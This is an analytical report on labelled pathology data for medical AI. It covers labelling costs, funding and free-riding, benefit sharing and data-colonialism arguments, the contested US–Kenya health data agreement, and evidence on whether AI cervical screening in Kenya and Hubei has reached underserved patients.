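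Two Iraqi pathologists graded nearly all the slides, and a Norwegian specialist graded 59 of them. At five minutes each, the 735 readings would take 61 hours and cost about $9,100 at American pay. The team names its funders but not the amounts, so the total cost is unknown. Judging by the list of tasks, the readings were probably a small part of the work.

More readings would have been useful, because the two Iraqi pathologists often disagreed. The first found no cancer on 164 slides and the second found none on 208, so the first saw cancer on at least 44 slides (13% of the total) where the second saw none. The second also gave the most aggressive grade to 86 slides, compared with 41 for the first. A model that agreed perfectly with one pathologist would appear seriously flawed when judged against the other's readings.

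Muhammad Ali and colleagues published all the grades in the dataset without a consensus and let users choose their own rule, such as taking the majority or the highest grade. This is honest and useful for studying disagreement, but a hospital must decide which slides show cancer before it can check whether a model misses cancers. Extra stains or a panel of specialists could settle many of the disputed slides, but would add to the cost.

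### Testing again after a change

A hospital that changes its stain or scanner has to repeat the test, but it doesn't have to label everything again. The PAR team scanned each slide three times and used the same grades for all 1,017 images, because the tissue does not change with the scanner. A hospital that keeps its labelled glass slides can test a new scanner for the price of scanning them.

Testing a new stain is more expensive because the laboratory has to cut fresh sections from the stored tissue blocks. The next section usually shows nearly the same tissue, but a small tumour may not extend into it, so a pathologist has to check at least the slides on which the model's output has changed. Cervical smears have no block to cut from, so each test of a new stain needs new samples and new labels, unless the laboratory has kept spare unstained slides from women with known diagnoses.

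## Who pays for labelled medical data, and who gains from it?

Public research agencies, charities and companies all pay for labelled medical data. Hospitals also pay, usually without a budget for it, when their staff label images during working hours. A project with 10,000 slides may then record no labelling cost, although the pathologists' time would be worth about $124,000 at American pay rates. In a hospital with few pathologists, this work makes patients wait longer for a diagnosis.

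### Grants

Governments have paid for some of the datasets that researchers share. The South Korean government funded the project in which three hospitals outlined tumours on their slides. The US National Institutes of Health is spending several million dollars on a standard collection of voice recordings for medical research, according to *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* (Yuhan, Swain and colleagues, 2026). In 2020, two philanthropies, the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org, joined Canada's International Development Research Centre to launch the Lacuna Fund, which gives grants for labelled datasets in poorer countries.

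African institutions are also setting up their own programmes. In August 2026 the South African Medical Research Council and the University of Cape Town opened an AI unit led by Nicola Mulder, a computational biologist. The unit will use African health data on cancer, diabetes, tuberculosis and HIV (Whitehead, 2026, *SAMRC and UCT Launch AI Unit Built Around African Health Data*).

Projects like the one in Erbil do not publish how much of this money goes into labelling. Researchers also complain that grants do not cover the work of sharing data. For *Data as scientific currency* (2024), Chabilall, Brown and colleagues interviewed 16 health researchers from 16 African countries between July 2022 and April 2023. Some said that cloud storage could become very expensive, that devices holding data broke down, and that colleagues gave up on sharing because they had no time to prepare the files.

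Grant conditions can work against small teams too. One researcher described funders who give teams a year after a study ends to publish, then require them to make the data public. A well-staffed group can write several papers in that year, but an overworked one may manage only one or two before others publish the rest from data it spent years collecting.

### Why users wait for one another to pay

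A dataset can go unfunded even when it is worth far more than it costs. Suppose that 20 hospitals would each gain $15,000 from a shared set of 10,000 labelled slides. Their combined gain would be $300,000, more than twice the labelling cost of $124,000, but no single hospital gains enough to pay for it alone. If all 20 split the cost equally, each would pay $6,200 and come out $8,800 ahead. A hospital that refused while the other 19 paid would come out $15,000 ahead, because it could still use the dataset. Each hospital therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and if enough of them wait, the slides don't get labelled.

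Economists call this the free-rider problem. With *N* users who each gain *b* from a dataset that costs *C*, it arises when

*b* < *C* < *N* × *b*

Charging for access would raise money but exclude the poorest users, even though one more copy costs almost nothing. A company that gains more than the dataset's cost, *C*, will pay for all of it, but then has a reason to keep the data from its rivals. If five companies each labelled their own 10,000 slides, they would spend $620,000 and more than 4,000 hours of pathologists' time, although one shared dataset might have been enough for all five.

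Academic researchers can even lose by sharing data. Several of the people Chabilall and colleagues interviewed feared that better-equipped groups would analyse the data faster and publish first. One recalled an NIH-funded consortium in which only two people were willing to share their data, although NIH policy required it.

A government can solve the problem within its borders by paying on behalf of all its hospitals, but it has less reason to consider the benefits to neighbouring countries. Labelled cervical smears from Tanzania might be useful in Kenya and Malawi, whose health ministries would contribute nothing. This is a good argument for international funding.

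Slides that a hospital labels to test a model locally are worth much less to anyone else, so free-riding is not the obstacle. The hospital gets nearly all of the benefit but may not have the money, and a funder that wants widely reusable data has little reason to help.

### Labelling for sale in India and Ghana

A company can pay a contractor to label medical data for it. iMerit's *Clinical-Grade, Cost-Smart* describes a service for a global pharmaceutical company in which pathologists in India label tissue slides and a pathologist in the United States reviews the labels, concentrating on difficult cases. iMerit bills most of the work at Indian rates.

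Suppose the first readers in such an arrangement spend five minutes on each of 10,000 slides and earn 10 cents a minute, the average staff rate at the Rwandan hospital in Butaro. An American then checks each slide for one minute at $149 an hour. The first readers would earn $5,000 for 833 hours, and the reviewer nearly $25,000 for 167 hours. Before the labelling company's fee, the client would save about $94,000 compared with paying Americans to do the first reading with no review. Indian pathologists may well earn more than 10 cents a minute, but most of the saving would still go to the client or the labelling company.

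Aya Data, which is headquartered in the United Kingdom and has its main delivery centre in Ghana, offers labelling by Ghanaian clinicians and radiologists. It also finds data for clients. For a European medical technology company, it obtained anonymised 3D scans of blood vessels from the University of Ghana Medical Centre's radiology department, and its own medical staff labelled them. Aya Data presents this partly as a way around the difficulty of collecting such data under Europe's strict privacy rules.

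Neither company advertises what its labellers earn, and Aya Data does not mention what the hospital or its patients received for the scans. The doctors gain paid work, which might persuade some of them not to emigrate. Whether Ghanaian patients gain or lose depends largely on what those doctors would otherwise have done with that time.

### What patients receive

The most detailed recent evidence on paying patients concerns voice recordings, not pathology. Yuhan and colleagues studied start-ups whose software checks speech for signs of illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, depression or diabetes. They approached 27 companies and interviewed representatives of the 11 that agreed. The video interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted up to half an hour. Two researchers separately sorted the answers into themes and then resolved their disagreements.

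Four companies in the study collected recordings in LMICs but intended their products mainly for high-income countries. One had recorded about 50,000 people in India and 10,000 in four African countries, but fewer than 1,000 in Europe. An interviewee from a Canadian company said that participants in India received "a few dollars a day" and that participants in the United States would receive "a lot more".

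These findings are less firm than they sound. The study's table lists five companies, not four, as collecting data in LMICs. The remark about pay came from one person at one company, and an interviewee from another said payment was not allowed in India. Participants in rich countries do not always receive money either. A French company paid nothing because payment is illegal there, and an Australian one relied on what its representative called the joy of participating.

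The evidence on markets is also thin. The supporting quotations come from the same Canadian company, which planned to launch in Canada first. An Argentine company in the sample collected recordings in Peru, Kenya and Ethiopia, among other places, but it also had clients in Latin America and Africa. However, the researchers, several of whom belong to a consortium that promotes ethical standards for voice data, recruited through that consortium, so companies with worse practices may have been less likely to take part.

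A voice company can recruit people directly, by telephone or over the internet, but a pathology company usually needs slides that a hospital holds from treating patients. The hospital therefore negotiates the deal, and the patients may never know about it. Ethics reviewers may also waive consent for anonymised slides, as they did in Erbil. Waiving consent is defensible for old slides, since tracing thousands of former patients would be expensive and intrusive, but it means that nobody in the negotiation has to ask what the patients would want in return.

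### Ownership, credit and access

Data can bring returns long after collection ends. Seven of the 11 voice companies had already built commercial products from their research data, and three more were doing so. Most kept at least some of their recordings to themselves. One interviewee said that the company would be partly responsible for a leak at a partner institution, and that researchers who share data risk being overtaken. Yuhan and colleagues observe that privacy and commercial motives are hard to separate, because a real privacy risk also gives companies a respectable reason to protect a commercial asset. But one company released some of its data openly, and another shared data with collaborators at no charge.

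For researchers, the main return is credit. One of the African scientists whom Chabilall and colleagues interviewed described "helicopter research", in which local scientists collect samples, foreign colleagues take them away for analysis, and the local team gets little recognition. Publications determine promotions, so being left off a paper can hurt a researcher's chances of promotion. Another interviewee complained that the people who produced virus sequences during the COVID-19 pandemic got no recognition when others used them to develop tests and vaccines. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common such treatment is, but they help explain why researchers who support sharing in principle hold on to their data.

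Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, describe Pfizer's ATLAS database, which holds more than 850,000 samples of drug-resistant microbes from 83 countries, including Kenya. Kenyan doctors use diagnostic software that developers built from it, but the database remains Pfizer's property. A hospital that supplied data to such a project has no claim to a lower price for the software unless its contract provides one.

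In Hubei's cervical screening programme, by contrast, a Chinese company served Chinese women at the provincial government's expense, so those women used the product that local data could help to improve. This required a domestic company and a government with money to spend, which few low-income countries have.

### The "data colonialism" argument

Critics often describe the flow of health data from poor countries to rich ones as data colonialism or digital colonialism. The idea is well established. Couture, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, found it in a review of 243 articles, the latest from 2021. It has since become more prominent as governments negotiate over data. The argument has five premises:

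1. Health data from poorer countries is valuable to people who develop AI and drugs.
2. The people and institutions that supply it are in a weak position to refuse or to set terms.
3. Companies and institutions in rich countries own what they make from it.
4. The suppliers get little in return.
5. Taking something valuable on these terms is unjust in much the same way as colonial extraction was.

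Its advocates conclude that the suppliers should control how others use their data and should share in the proceeds.

In pathology, the first premise is mostly not true yet, though it could become true. Developers of foundation models have so far used few slides from poorer countries. Data from these countries is more valuable where rich countries have no substitute, as with a new virus or a disease that is rare elsewhere.

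The second premise has some support. In *America First, Africa Last?* (2026), Sekalala, Lake and colleagues argue that African governments negotiate over data under severe financial pressure after cuts in foreign aid. Couture and colleagues report concern about "ethics dumping", in which researchers working in places with less oversight use practices that their own country would not allow. But not all suppliers are powerless. In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the company Worldcoin to delete all the biometric data it had collected from about 300,000 Kenyans (Munga and Mosero, *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

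The third premise, about ownership, is easier to check because contracts and patents record who owns what. It holds for most commercial products, but much less for datasets and models that anyone may download, such as the public slides used for the $230 workstation from Chicago.

The fourth premise depends on what counts as a return. Kakraba and colleagues discuss AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians in Nairobi and runs on OpenAI's models. Across nearly 40,000 patient visits, it reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. They object that Kenya gained no ownership of the model and no share of the profits. Even if that is true, patients who got the right treatment because of the tool still gained something. They also assert that data from the clinics went into training OpenAI's models, but cite no evidence for this there. This claim matters because it would make the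 clinics suppliers of data to OpenAI as well as customers.

The fifth premise's comparison with colonialism has met the most resistance. Kakraba and colleagues liken the flow of data to the nineteenth-century trade in rubber and gold. Unlike a country that exports gold, a hospital that sends a copy of a slide still has the slide and can use it again, so sharing data does not by itself make the supplier poorer.

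This is a good reply to the claim that the supplier has lost something, but only a partial reply to the charge of unfairness. Some of the advantages of data can be used up. Only one team can publish a finding first, and a company with exclusive rights can keep others out of a market. Privacy also cannot be restored once a file has leaked. Even if the supplier loses nothing, it may still be unfair for the developer to take all the profit.

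Defenders of open data add that it helps local researchers, who can combine their own few cases with large foreign collections. That is true for those with computers, storage and time. One scientist in the African interviews warned that without the resources to develop your data further, "you'll be the last to benefit". Even when everyone has the same right of access, the gains go mostly to those best equipped to use the data. This is a stronger argument for funding local researchers than for closing the data.

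Another objection is that restrictions can harm the patients they are meant to protect. If a country's slides stay out of training sets, models may work less well for its people. Critics of digital colonialism also recognise this danger. Couture and colleagues apply the term to systems that developers build from rich countries' data and that then recommend treatments poorer countries cannot provide. The literature therefore contains objections both to taking data from poorer countries and to building models without it. A ban on exporting data addresses the first objection but may worsen the second problem.

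How much local patients would lose is uncertain. DeepGEM, the lung cancer model from China, performed poorly in Boston patients of Asian ancestry, which suggests that adding data from a neglected population does not guarantee a better model for that population. But without local data, nobody can check how well a model works for local patients.

### Can the data stay at home?

Kakraba and colleagues propose federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving patients' records. A coordinating computer sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own labelled data and returns only the model's new internal numbers. The coordinator averages these and sends out the result for another round. In the usual method, hospitals with more data count for more:

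*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … ) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )

Here *w*₁ is the first hospital's version of the model and *n*₁ is the number of cases it trained on.

The method keeps the slides under the hospital's control, so it could avoid both a ban on exports and a loss of accuracy. But if a laboratory with 530 cases, about a year's work in Tanguiéta, joined a hospital with 50,000, the laboratory would have about 1% of the weight in the average, and the model might hardly reflect its patients. Every hospital also has to label its own data and run computers powerful enough for training. Kakraba and colleagues acknowledge that the computing costs are high, and want funders to pay for equipment in poorer countries rather than for large central archives.

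Federated learning also does not determine who owns the finished model. A company could coordinate the training without seeing any of the slides and still patent the result. The hospitals would need a contract that gave them a share.

### What benefit sharing would cost

Benefit sharing means terms that return money, access, ownership or skills to the people and institutions that supplied data. Munga and Mosero mention access to the resulting diagnostics and vaccines, technology transfer, research partnerships and investment in a country's data systems. The costs of these benefits differ greatly. The table uses a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 slides from 10,000 patients, which would cost about $124,000 to label at American pay rates.

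| Term | Who gains | Cost to the developer or funder |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship and credit | Local researchers | Almost nothing |
| $3 for each patient | Patients | $30,000, plus the cost of reaching them |
| Free software for 10,000 slides a year | The hospital and its future patients | About $100 a year in computing, plus any fees the hospital would have paid |
| A scanner with five years' upkeep | The hospital and its future patients | $150,000 |
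| A 2% royalty | The hospital or government | $20,000 for every $1 million in sales |

Crediting data contributors is cheap, so failing to do it is hard to excuse. GISAID, an international database of virus sequences, makes such credit a condition of access, and Sekalala and colleagues cite this as a partial model. However, credit does not help patients get a diagnosis.

Free software looks like the best bargain. It costs the developer little to run, although support and updates would add to that. The hospital could save €10,000 to €30,000 a year at the Dutch estimate of €1 to €3 per image. A hospital that cannot scan its slides would get more from a scanner, but a scanner costs more than labelling the whole dataset.

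Royalties appeal to people who want a share of the profits, but they leave the supplier with most of the risk. If one dataset in ten leads to a product that earns $5 million over its lifetime, a 2% royalty would pay the supplier $100,000 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $10,000 per dataset. A hospital that needs equipment now might reasonably prefer a smaller payment in advance, while a national health service that supplies many datasets can wait for the occasional success.

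It is also hard to decide how large a share a supplier has earned. Kakraba and colleagues ask whether data that improves a model's performance by 20% should earn 20% of the revenue or ownership. But the improvement depends on what data the developer already has. Suppose guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, slides from either of two hospitals would bring a model to 0.85, and slides from both would bring it to 0.87. If credit depends on the order of joining, the second hospital has contributed only 0.02 of the total gain of 0.37, or about 5%. If order doesn't matter, each has contributed half. The hospitals and the developer have to choose between these rules in the contract, before anyone knows the results.

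Shared ownership may cost nothing at first, but several parties must then agree to every later licence. The main precedent is H3Africa, a research programme on the genetics of African populations, which set up sample banks in three regions of the continent, with committees led by African scientists to govern the data. Such institutions need funding every year, and a single dataset of a few hundred slides could hardly justify one.

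Any terms have to bind later users as well as the first one. A researcher in the African interviews had promised to share any money with the community that took part in a study, but could not promise that strangers who reused the data would do the same. Another said that ethics committees ask how a study will benefit the population, but that nobody checks afterwards whether it did. Contracts also need to cover what happens to the data if a company fails. One of the voice companies ran out of money and shut down while it still held recordings of psychiatric patients, and none of the 11 interviewees described a plan for such an event.

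Generous terms raise the cost of a dataset and could drive away a hesitant funder. They may also bring forward data that researchers would otherwise withhold for fear of exploitation. Well-chosen terms, such as credit and free use, cost so little that they could easily bring forward more data than they deter.

### The US–Kenya health agreement

The sharpest political dispute over these questions concerns health data in general, not labelled images or AI. On 4 December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement. The United States committed $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million, mainly to fight HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Kenya was the first of 22 African countries to sign such an agreement within three months, under a new American policy that replaced much of the earlier aid system.

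The agreement and a related data-sharing agreement gave the United States access to Kenyan health information systems, including disease surveillance and electronic medical records, and provided for sharing genetic data on pathogens. According to Munga and Mosero, the terms neither authorised nor prohibited using the data for other purposes, such as training AI models. They set no binding limits on passing the data on and left benefit sharing for later negotiation. Mosero is a former deputy data commissioner of Kenya who contributed to its digital health law.

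The Kenyan government replied that it would share only aggregated and anonymised data. JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) also cites clauses that protected Kenya's ownership of the data and gave Kenyan law priority in any conflict. These protections are real, but owning the data matters less when the contract does not limit what the US may do with its copy. The Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK), one of the petitioners who challenged the deal in court, argued that Kenyan courts would have no power to recall data or supervise its use abroad.

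The case went back and forth for a year:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The High Court suspends the parts of the agreement that allow the transfer of health data |
| 19 December 2025 | The High Court suspends the whole agreement until it can hear the case |
| 12 May 2026 | The Court of Appeal lifts the suspension |
| October 2026 | The Court of Appeal gives its reasons and lets the programme proceed while the legal dispute continues |
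| 8 December 2026 | The High Court annuls both agreements |

In October, the appeal judges held that the public interest in continuing treatment outweighed the risks of letting the agreement proceed, because patients who lost their HIV, tuberculosis or malaria treatment could die, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. The government had told the court that the programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans. The judges did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional.

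The High Court's December ruling rested on Article 10 of the constitution, which sets out national values and principles of governance. According to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), Justice Patricia Nyaundi found that the process leading to both agreements had breached Article 10's requirements of public participation, transparency and accountability. KELIN is a Kenyan health-rights group, and two of its staff co-wrote the article by Sekalala and colleagues against the American deals. KELIN reports that the court considered the agreement binding but not a treaty, and held that the government could not commit the public to it without meaningful participation.

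ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) and Channel Africa's *Kenyan court declares $1.6 bln US health pact unconstitutional* both report that the judge also found the data-sharing agreement itself unconstitutional. Neither reports a finding that anyone misused data or that the United States owed Kenya a share of the benefits. The ruling therefore gives clearer support to the critics' complaint about how the government made the deal than to their claim that the exchange was colonial.

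If the objection was only to the process, a future government could bring back similar terms after proper consultation. Other countries have bargained over the terms themselves. Zimbabwe rejected its deal over data sharing, and negotiators in Zambia reportedly questioned a commitment to share data for up to 25 years in return for five years of aid. When the United States announced a deal with Senegal, it said the deal gave it no access to private patient data.

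Kenya's case also shows why it is hard to price data bundled with aid. The $1.6 billion was for medicines, health workers and other services, and the agreement set no separate price for the data. A government that thought the data terms unfair could not refuse them without putting the treatment at risk. When the High Court annulled the agreements, the Kenyan government asked it to suspend the ruling for 30 days to allow diplomatic and legislative consultations, and the court refused.

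## Have AI pathology tools reached underserved patients?

The terms on which a hospital shares its slides matter to patients only if a tool made from such slides eventually reaches them. Evidence that a tool works can mean anything from correct answers on stored images to fewer deaths, so it helps to separate six levels:

1. The software is accurate on stored images.
2. It is accurate in a working clinic, on samples that local staff have just collected, stained and scanned.
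3. Patients receive the results.
4. Patients who need treatment get it.
5. Their health improves, compared with what would have happened without the software.
6. The gain goes to people who had no service before.

An AI tool that reads cervical smears accurately does not help a woman who never receives her result. A screening programme can also save lives without reaching many underserved patients, if most of the women it serves live in cities and already had a gynaecologist.

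Most of the tools described so far have evidence only at level 1. PRET, nnMIL, BlurryScope and the $230 workstation from Chicago were tested on slides whose diagnoses were already known. LitePath and the New York model that predicts EGFR mutations reached level 2 because they were also run on new patients, but in cancer services that already had pathologists. The Dutch trial of AI for lymph nodes reached level 3 in a rich country. The Ugandan trials of a smartphone device took place in ordinary clinics, but they measured how easy the device was to use, not how often it was right.

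### Cervical smears in rural Kenya

*Point-of-Care Digital Cytology With Artificial Intelligence for Cervical Cancer Screening* (Holmström, Linder and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test at level 2. Between September 2018 and September 2019, nurses at a clinic in Kinondo, about 40 kilometres south of Mombasa, took smears from 740 women with HIV. Staff scanned the stained slides in the next room, and software searched each image for low-grade changes, which often disappear on their own, and high-grade changes, which are more likely to become cancer. The team trained the software on 16,133 small regions they had marked on 350 of the slides, and kept the other 390 slides for testing.

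Their summary gives a sensitivity of 96 to 100%, and a specificity of 93 to 99% for high-grade lesions. It is easy to read these figures as a pair, but the sensitivity is for smears with any abnormality, low-grade or worse. Each range also combines two comparisons with different experts:

| Compared with | Any abnormality: sensitivity | Any abnormality: specificity | High-grade: sensitivity | High-grade: specificity |
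|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote experts reading the images | 95.7% (45 of 47) | 84.7% | 85.7% (24 of 28) | 98.5% |
| Local pathologist reading the glass slides | 100% (19 of 19) | 78.4% | 100% (5 of 5) | 93.3% |

The software classed the four high-grade smears it got wrong as low-grade, so it would still have flagged those women. But the second comparison included only five high-grade cases, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 48%.

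A bigger difficulty is the reference standard, the diagnosis against which the team judged the software. The study used two, both experts' readings, because no biopsies were available. For one, a technician who specialises in smears screened all the digital images remotely, and a pathologist reviewed the abnormal ones and a tenth of the rest. For the other, a second pathologist, in Mombasa, read the glass slides independently. The remote experts found 28 high-grade smears and the local pathologist found 5 in the same set. At least one reading must have been wrong about many of the women, and only biopsies could have settled which. The remote experts had also helped to train the software, which may explain why it agreed with them more often.

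A pathologist can reach different diagnoses when reading the same biopsy under a microscope and on a screen. In *The role of telepathology in diagnosis of pre-malignant and malignant cervical lesions* (Mremi, Bentzer and colleagues, 2022), a pathologist at a referral hospital in northern Tanzania read 175 cervical biopsies under the microscope and then, at least three months later, as scanned images. The study did not use AI. It reports 87% agreement, although the counts in its table give 84%, and most of the matches were normal biopsies. Of the 27 biopsies first classed as cancer or as moderate or severe precancer, the pathologist read seven as normal on screen. Software that perfectly copied an expert's reading of the images could therefore still miss serious disease.

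Holmström and colleagues also left out 29 of the test slides because the local pathologist judged them unreadable. In routine use, somebody would have to spot such slides and ask the women to come back. The software cleared 268 of the remaining 361 slides and missed two smears that the remote experts read as low-grade. It could have spared a specialist from reading about three-quarters of the slides, which matters where specialists are scarce.

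The women learned their results, and the study paid for treatment after an abnormal smear. That is more than most accuracy studies offer, but the published results cover only accuracy, so the study belongs at level 2. All the women were already attending an HIV programme. Women not already attending a clinic would be harder to find and call back.

### What happened when the system spread

The team later opened a training centre at their main site and took the system to other primary-care hospitals in Kenya and Tanzania. In October 2025 Linder and colleagues reported a turnaround of 10 to 40 minutes, but in the 2021 study uploading an image alone took that long. Staff must also stain and scan the slide, and a remote expert must check the result, so a woman would probably wait longer.

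The power cuts, unreliable reagents and changing stain batches at these hospitals also weaken the 2021 results, because the sensitivities apply to the stains the clinic was using at the time and may not hold if a hospital changes supplier. The HPV tests that the project offered alongside the smears also often came late, because the hospitals had trouble buying consumables.

Linder and colleagues write that their work with local health authorities ensured that women with precancer or cancer had the diagnosis confirmed from tissue and received timely treatment. If so, the system has reached level 4. But their account doesn't include how many women were screened, told their results or treated, and local treatment capacity was limited. The team does not appear to have published a later trial. Their main technical recommendation is software that runs on site without an internet connection, which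 would remove the upload but would not address the stains.

### AI microscopes in primary care laboratories

Few other teams have tested AI microscopy in places like Kinondo. For *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories* (2026), von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues searched four databases in October 2024 for studies from laboratories that a technician can run without a pathologist on site. They screened 3,403 papers and kept 22.

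That ratio makes the gap look worse than it is, because any broad search turns up many irrelevant papers. The reasons for exclusion are more informative. The reviewers excluded 71 papers because the work took place outside primary care laboratories, and 58 because the software found cells or parasites without giving a diagnosis for the whole sample.

Twelve of the 22 studies used blood, mostly to look for malaria. Four used urine, two stool and one sputum. Only three concerned cytology, two using cervical smears and one using cells from the mouth. None used tissue, because these laboratories cannot cut sections from wax blocks. The reviewers would have accepted needle samples from breast lumps but found no study that used them, so the review provides no direct evidence on diagnosing breast lumps.

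In seven studies, researchers compared both the software and a human microscopist with another test, often a more accurate one such as a DNA test for malaria. The software was more sensitive than the microscopist in six of the studies, but less specific in four of those six. At one site in a Peruvian malaria study, it detected 52% of infections and the microscopists detected 42%, but it correctly cleared only 70% of uninfected people, compared with the microscopists' 97%. Human checking can remove many of these false alarms. In a Sudanese malaria study, having people review what the software had flagged raised specificity by 29.5% and lowered sensitivity by only 0.9%. With this approach, the laboratory still needs someone, on site or remote, who can recognise a parasite.

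von Bahr and colleagues conclude that AI microscopy can match standard methods for several diseases. They defined this as a sensitivity and specificity above 80%, or a close correlation for blood counts, which is a generous threshold for screening. They also warn that some teams trained and tested their software on samples from the same collection, a weakness that the usual checklist for bias does not detect. The Kenyan smear study has this weakness, since all its slides came from one clinic. It is one of at least four studies in the review by members of the reviewers' own group.

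The review included only studies of diagnostic accuracy. It would have excluded a trial that counted treated patients or deaths but did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show that no such trials exist. It does show that the work in these laboratories had reached level 2.

Blood analysis seems to be at a similar stage in Africa. Some commercial analysers already use AI to classify blood cells, but *Artificial intelligence in haematology laboratory diagnosis* (Osman, 2026) finds that most such systems remain in controlled research settings and describes the African work as pilots.

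### Hubei's free screening programme

AI-read pathology has reached very large numbers of patients in the Chinese province of Hubei. *Performance of a Full-Coverage Cervical Cancer Screening Program* (Ji, Yao and colleagues, 2024) analyses the first months of a programme that offers a free smear to every woman aged 35 to 64. The programme followed the smaller one of 2017 to 2021 that Zhu and colleagues described, and the same company, Landing, processed the samples in Wuhan.

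| | 2017–2021 | July 2022–January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 1,518,972 | 1,704,461 |
| Abnormal smears | 86,648 (5.7%) | 99,473 (5.8%) |
| Biopsies with results | 19,495 | 18,261 |
| Precancers | 2,785 | 1,863 |
| Cancers | 191 | 93 |
| Precancers and cancers per 1,000 women | 1.96 | 1.15 |

(The text of the newer study gives 199,473 abnormal smears, but its own table adds up to 99,473.)

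The later programme confirmed fewer cases per 1,000 women, probably in part because its follow-up was incomplete. Some women with abnormal smears went to large city hospitals, whose biopsy results never reached the programme's records. Others may not have had time for a biopsy before the analysis ended, as COVID-19 disrupted services in December and January. The true number of cases among the 1.7 million women is therefore likely to be higher than 1,956. Another possible reason for the difference is that the earlier programme started with poorer rural women, who may have had more untreated disease.

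The government paid 49 yuan (about $7) per woman, and the women paid nothing. Of this, 27 yuan went to the testing company, 19 to the local institutions that took the samples and examined women with abnormal results, and 3 to the women's federation staff who encouraged women to attend. The money covered close examination of the cervix and biopsies, but the list of costs doesn't include treatment.

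*Factors Influencing Universal Coverage of AI-Assisted Cervical Cancer Screening* describes interviews with 14 of the programme's managers between January and August 2024. Several hospital managers complained that the payment per woman had fallen from 66 to 49 yuan after the introduction of AI, and that they lost money on screening. If these unaudited claims are right, the programme's price is low partly because hospitals absorb some of the cost, and a country that copied the price would need hospitals able to do the same.

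#### How much of the work did the software do?

Ji and colleagues calculate that AI made the programme 87.5 times as efficient as manual reading. They compare the laboratory's record of 35,000 smears a day, using AI and four senior pathologists, to the 400 a day that four pathologists could read unaided. The comparison leaves out the trained health workers who looked at every result.

The four pathologists would also have had a very heavy workload, because they had to check every abnormal smear and a tenth of the normal ones. On a day with 35,000 smears, that is about 5,300 checks, or more than 1,300 each, which leaves about 22 seconds per check in an eight-hour day. The software speeds up the work by selecting the 20 most suspicious areas on each slide, and pathologists from other hospitals may have helped, as they did in the earlier programme. Even so, a pathologist working at that pace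 mostly confirms what the software and the health workers have already decided.

Outside specialists rechecked 170 smears, or one in 10,000, and 50 biopsies, and agreed with nearly all the original results. That sample is far too small to show how many lesions the programme missed. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of Landing's system, covered 0.7 million women. Ji and colleagues cite its finding that software and human readers agreed on 94.7% of smears, but lesions that both missed would count as agreement. Researchers with posts at Landing or its institutes took part in the Zhu, Ji and Bao studies.

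The size of the programme is also uncertain. *Factors Influencing Universal Coverage* reports that it served about 12.67 million women within three years, and most of the hospital managers said that coverage was essentially universal. But 12.67 million is the province's entire eligible population, so the figure would be right only if every eligible woman had been screened. China Daily reported nearly 5.27 million screenings by June 2024, about 42% of the larger figure, which is better understood as the number of women entitled to a free test. Even the smaller figure is far more than any other AI pathology programme discussed here has reached.

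### Did screening prevent cancers and deaths?

The only evidence at level 5 comes from *AI to Address Cervical Cancer Screening Challenges*, slides that Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) presented at a health forum in the Philippines. They compared rural women in Hubei who had taken part in AI-assisted screening between 2018 and 2020 with similar women who had not, and followed all 1.76 million to 2023.

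The screened women were diagnosed with cervical cancer at 53% of the rate of the other women (hazard ratio 0.53) and died from it at 74% of the rate (plausible range 56% to 98%). As expected with screening, the screened group had 18% more cancers in the first year, because screening finds cancers that would otherwise have come to light later. In years two to five, it had 65% fewer.

These women were not randomly assigned to screening. Women who accept an invitation often take better care of their health in other ways, and may live closer to a clinic. Ma and colleagues matched the two groups on demographic characteristics, but matching cannot remove unrecorded differences. Precancers usually take many years to become cancer, so a near-halving of cancers within five years is a large effect, and selection may account for some of it. The result for deaths is less certain, since the upper end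 of its range is close to no effect.

The screened women who needed hospital treatment for precancer or cancer also had cheaper stays, with a median cost of $1,882 against $2,818. This difference is limited evidence of benefit because screening finds many early lesions that cost little to treat, which lowers the median even if no woman's treatment becomes cheaper.

The study compares screening with no screening, so it cannot show that software reads smears better than people do. For underserved women, no screening may well be the right comparison, provided that the software made screening possible. The interviews give some evidence that it did. One hospital manager said that their area could screen only 4,000 women a year by hand and now screened more than 73,000.

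Ma and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 93.5% and a specificity of 94.5% for moderate precancer or worse. Women with normal smears do not usually have a biopsy, so some missed lesions probably went unrecorded, and the true sensitivity may be lower. About one in 24 women with positive results (2,043 of 48,701) had moderate precancer or worse.

Low attendance for biopsies limited the 2017–2021 programme more than the software's errors did. Of the women whom doctors advised to have a biopsy, 64% had one. The software's sensitivity was 93.5%, so if women with disease were no more likely to attend than the others, the programme confirmed at most about 60 of every 100 serious lesions. Perfect software would have raised that to 64, while 80% attendance with the existing software would have raised it to 75.

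| Study | Highest level with published figures | Main evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Holmström and colleagues, Kenya | 2 | Biopsies, and the number of women treated |
| The other 21 studies in the review by von Bahr and colleagues | 2 | What happened to patients after the test |
| Linder and colleagues, Kenya and Tanzania | None, though they describe levels 3 and 4 | Any count of patients |
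| Bao and colleagues, China | 2 | Lesions that software and readers both missed |
| Zhu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, Hubei | 3, with biopsies for some women | The number of women treated |
| Ma and colleagues, Hubei | 5 | A randomised comparison |

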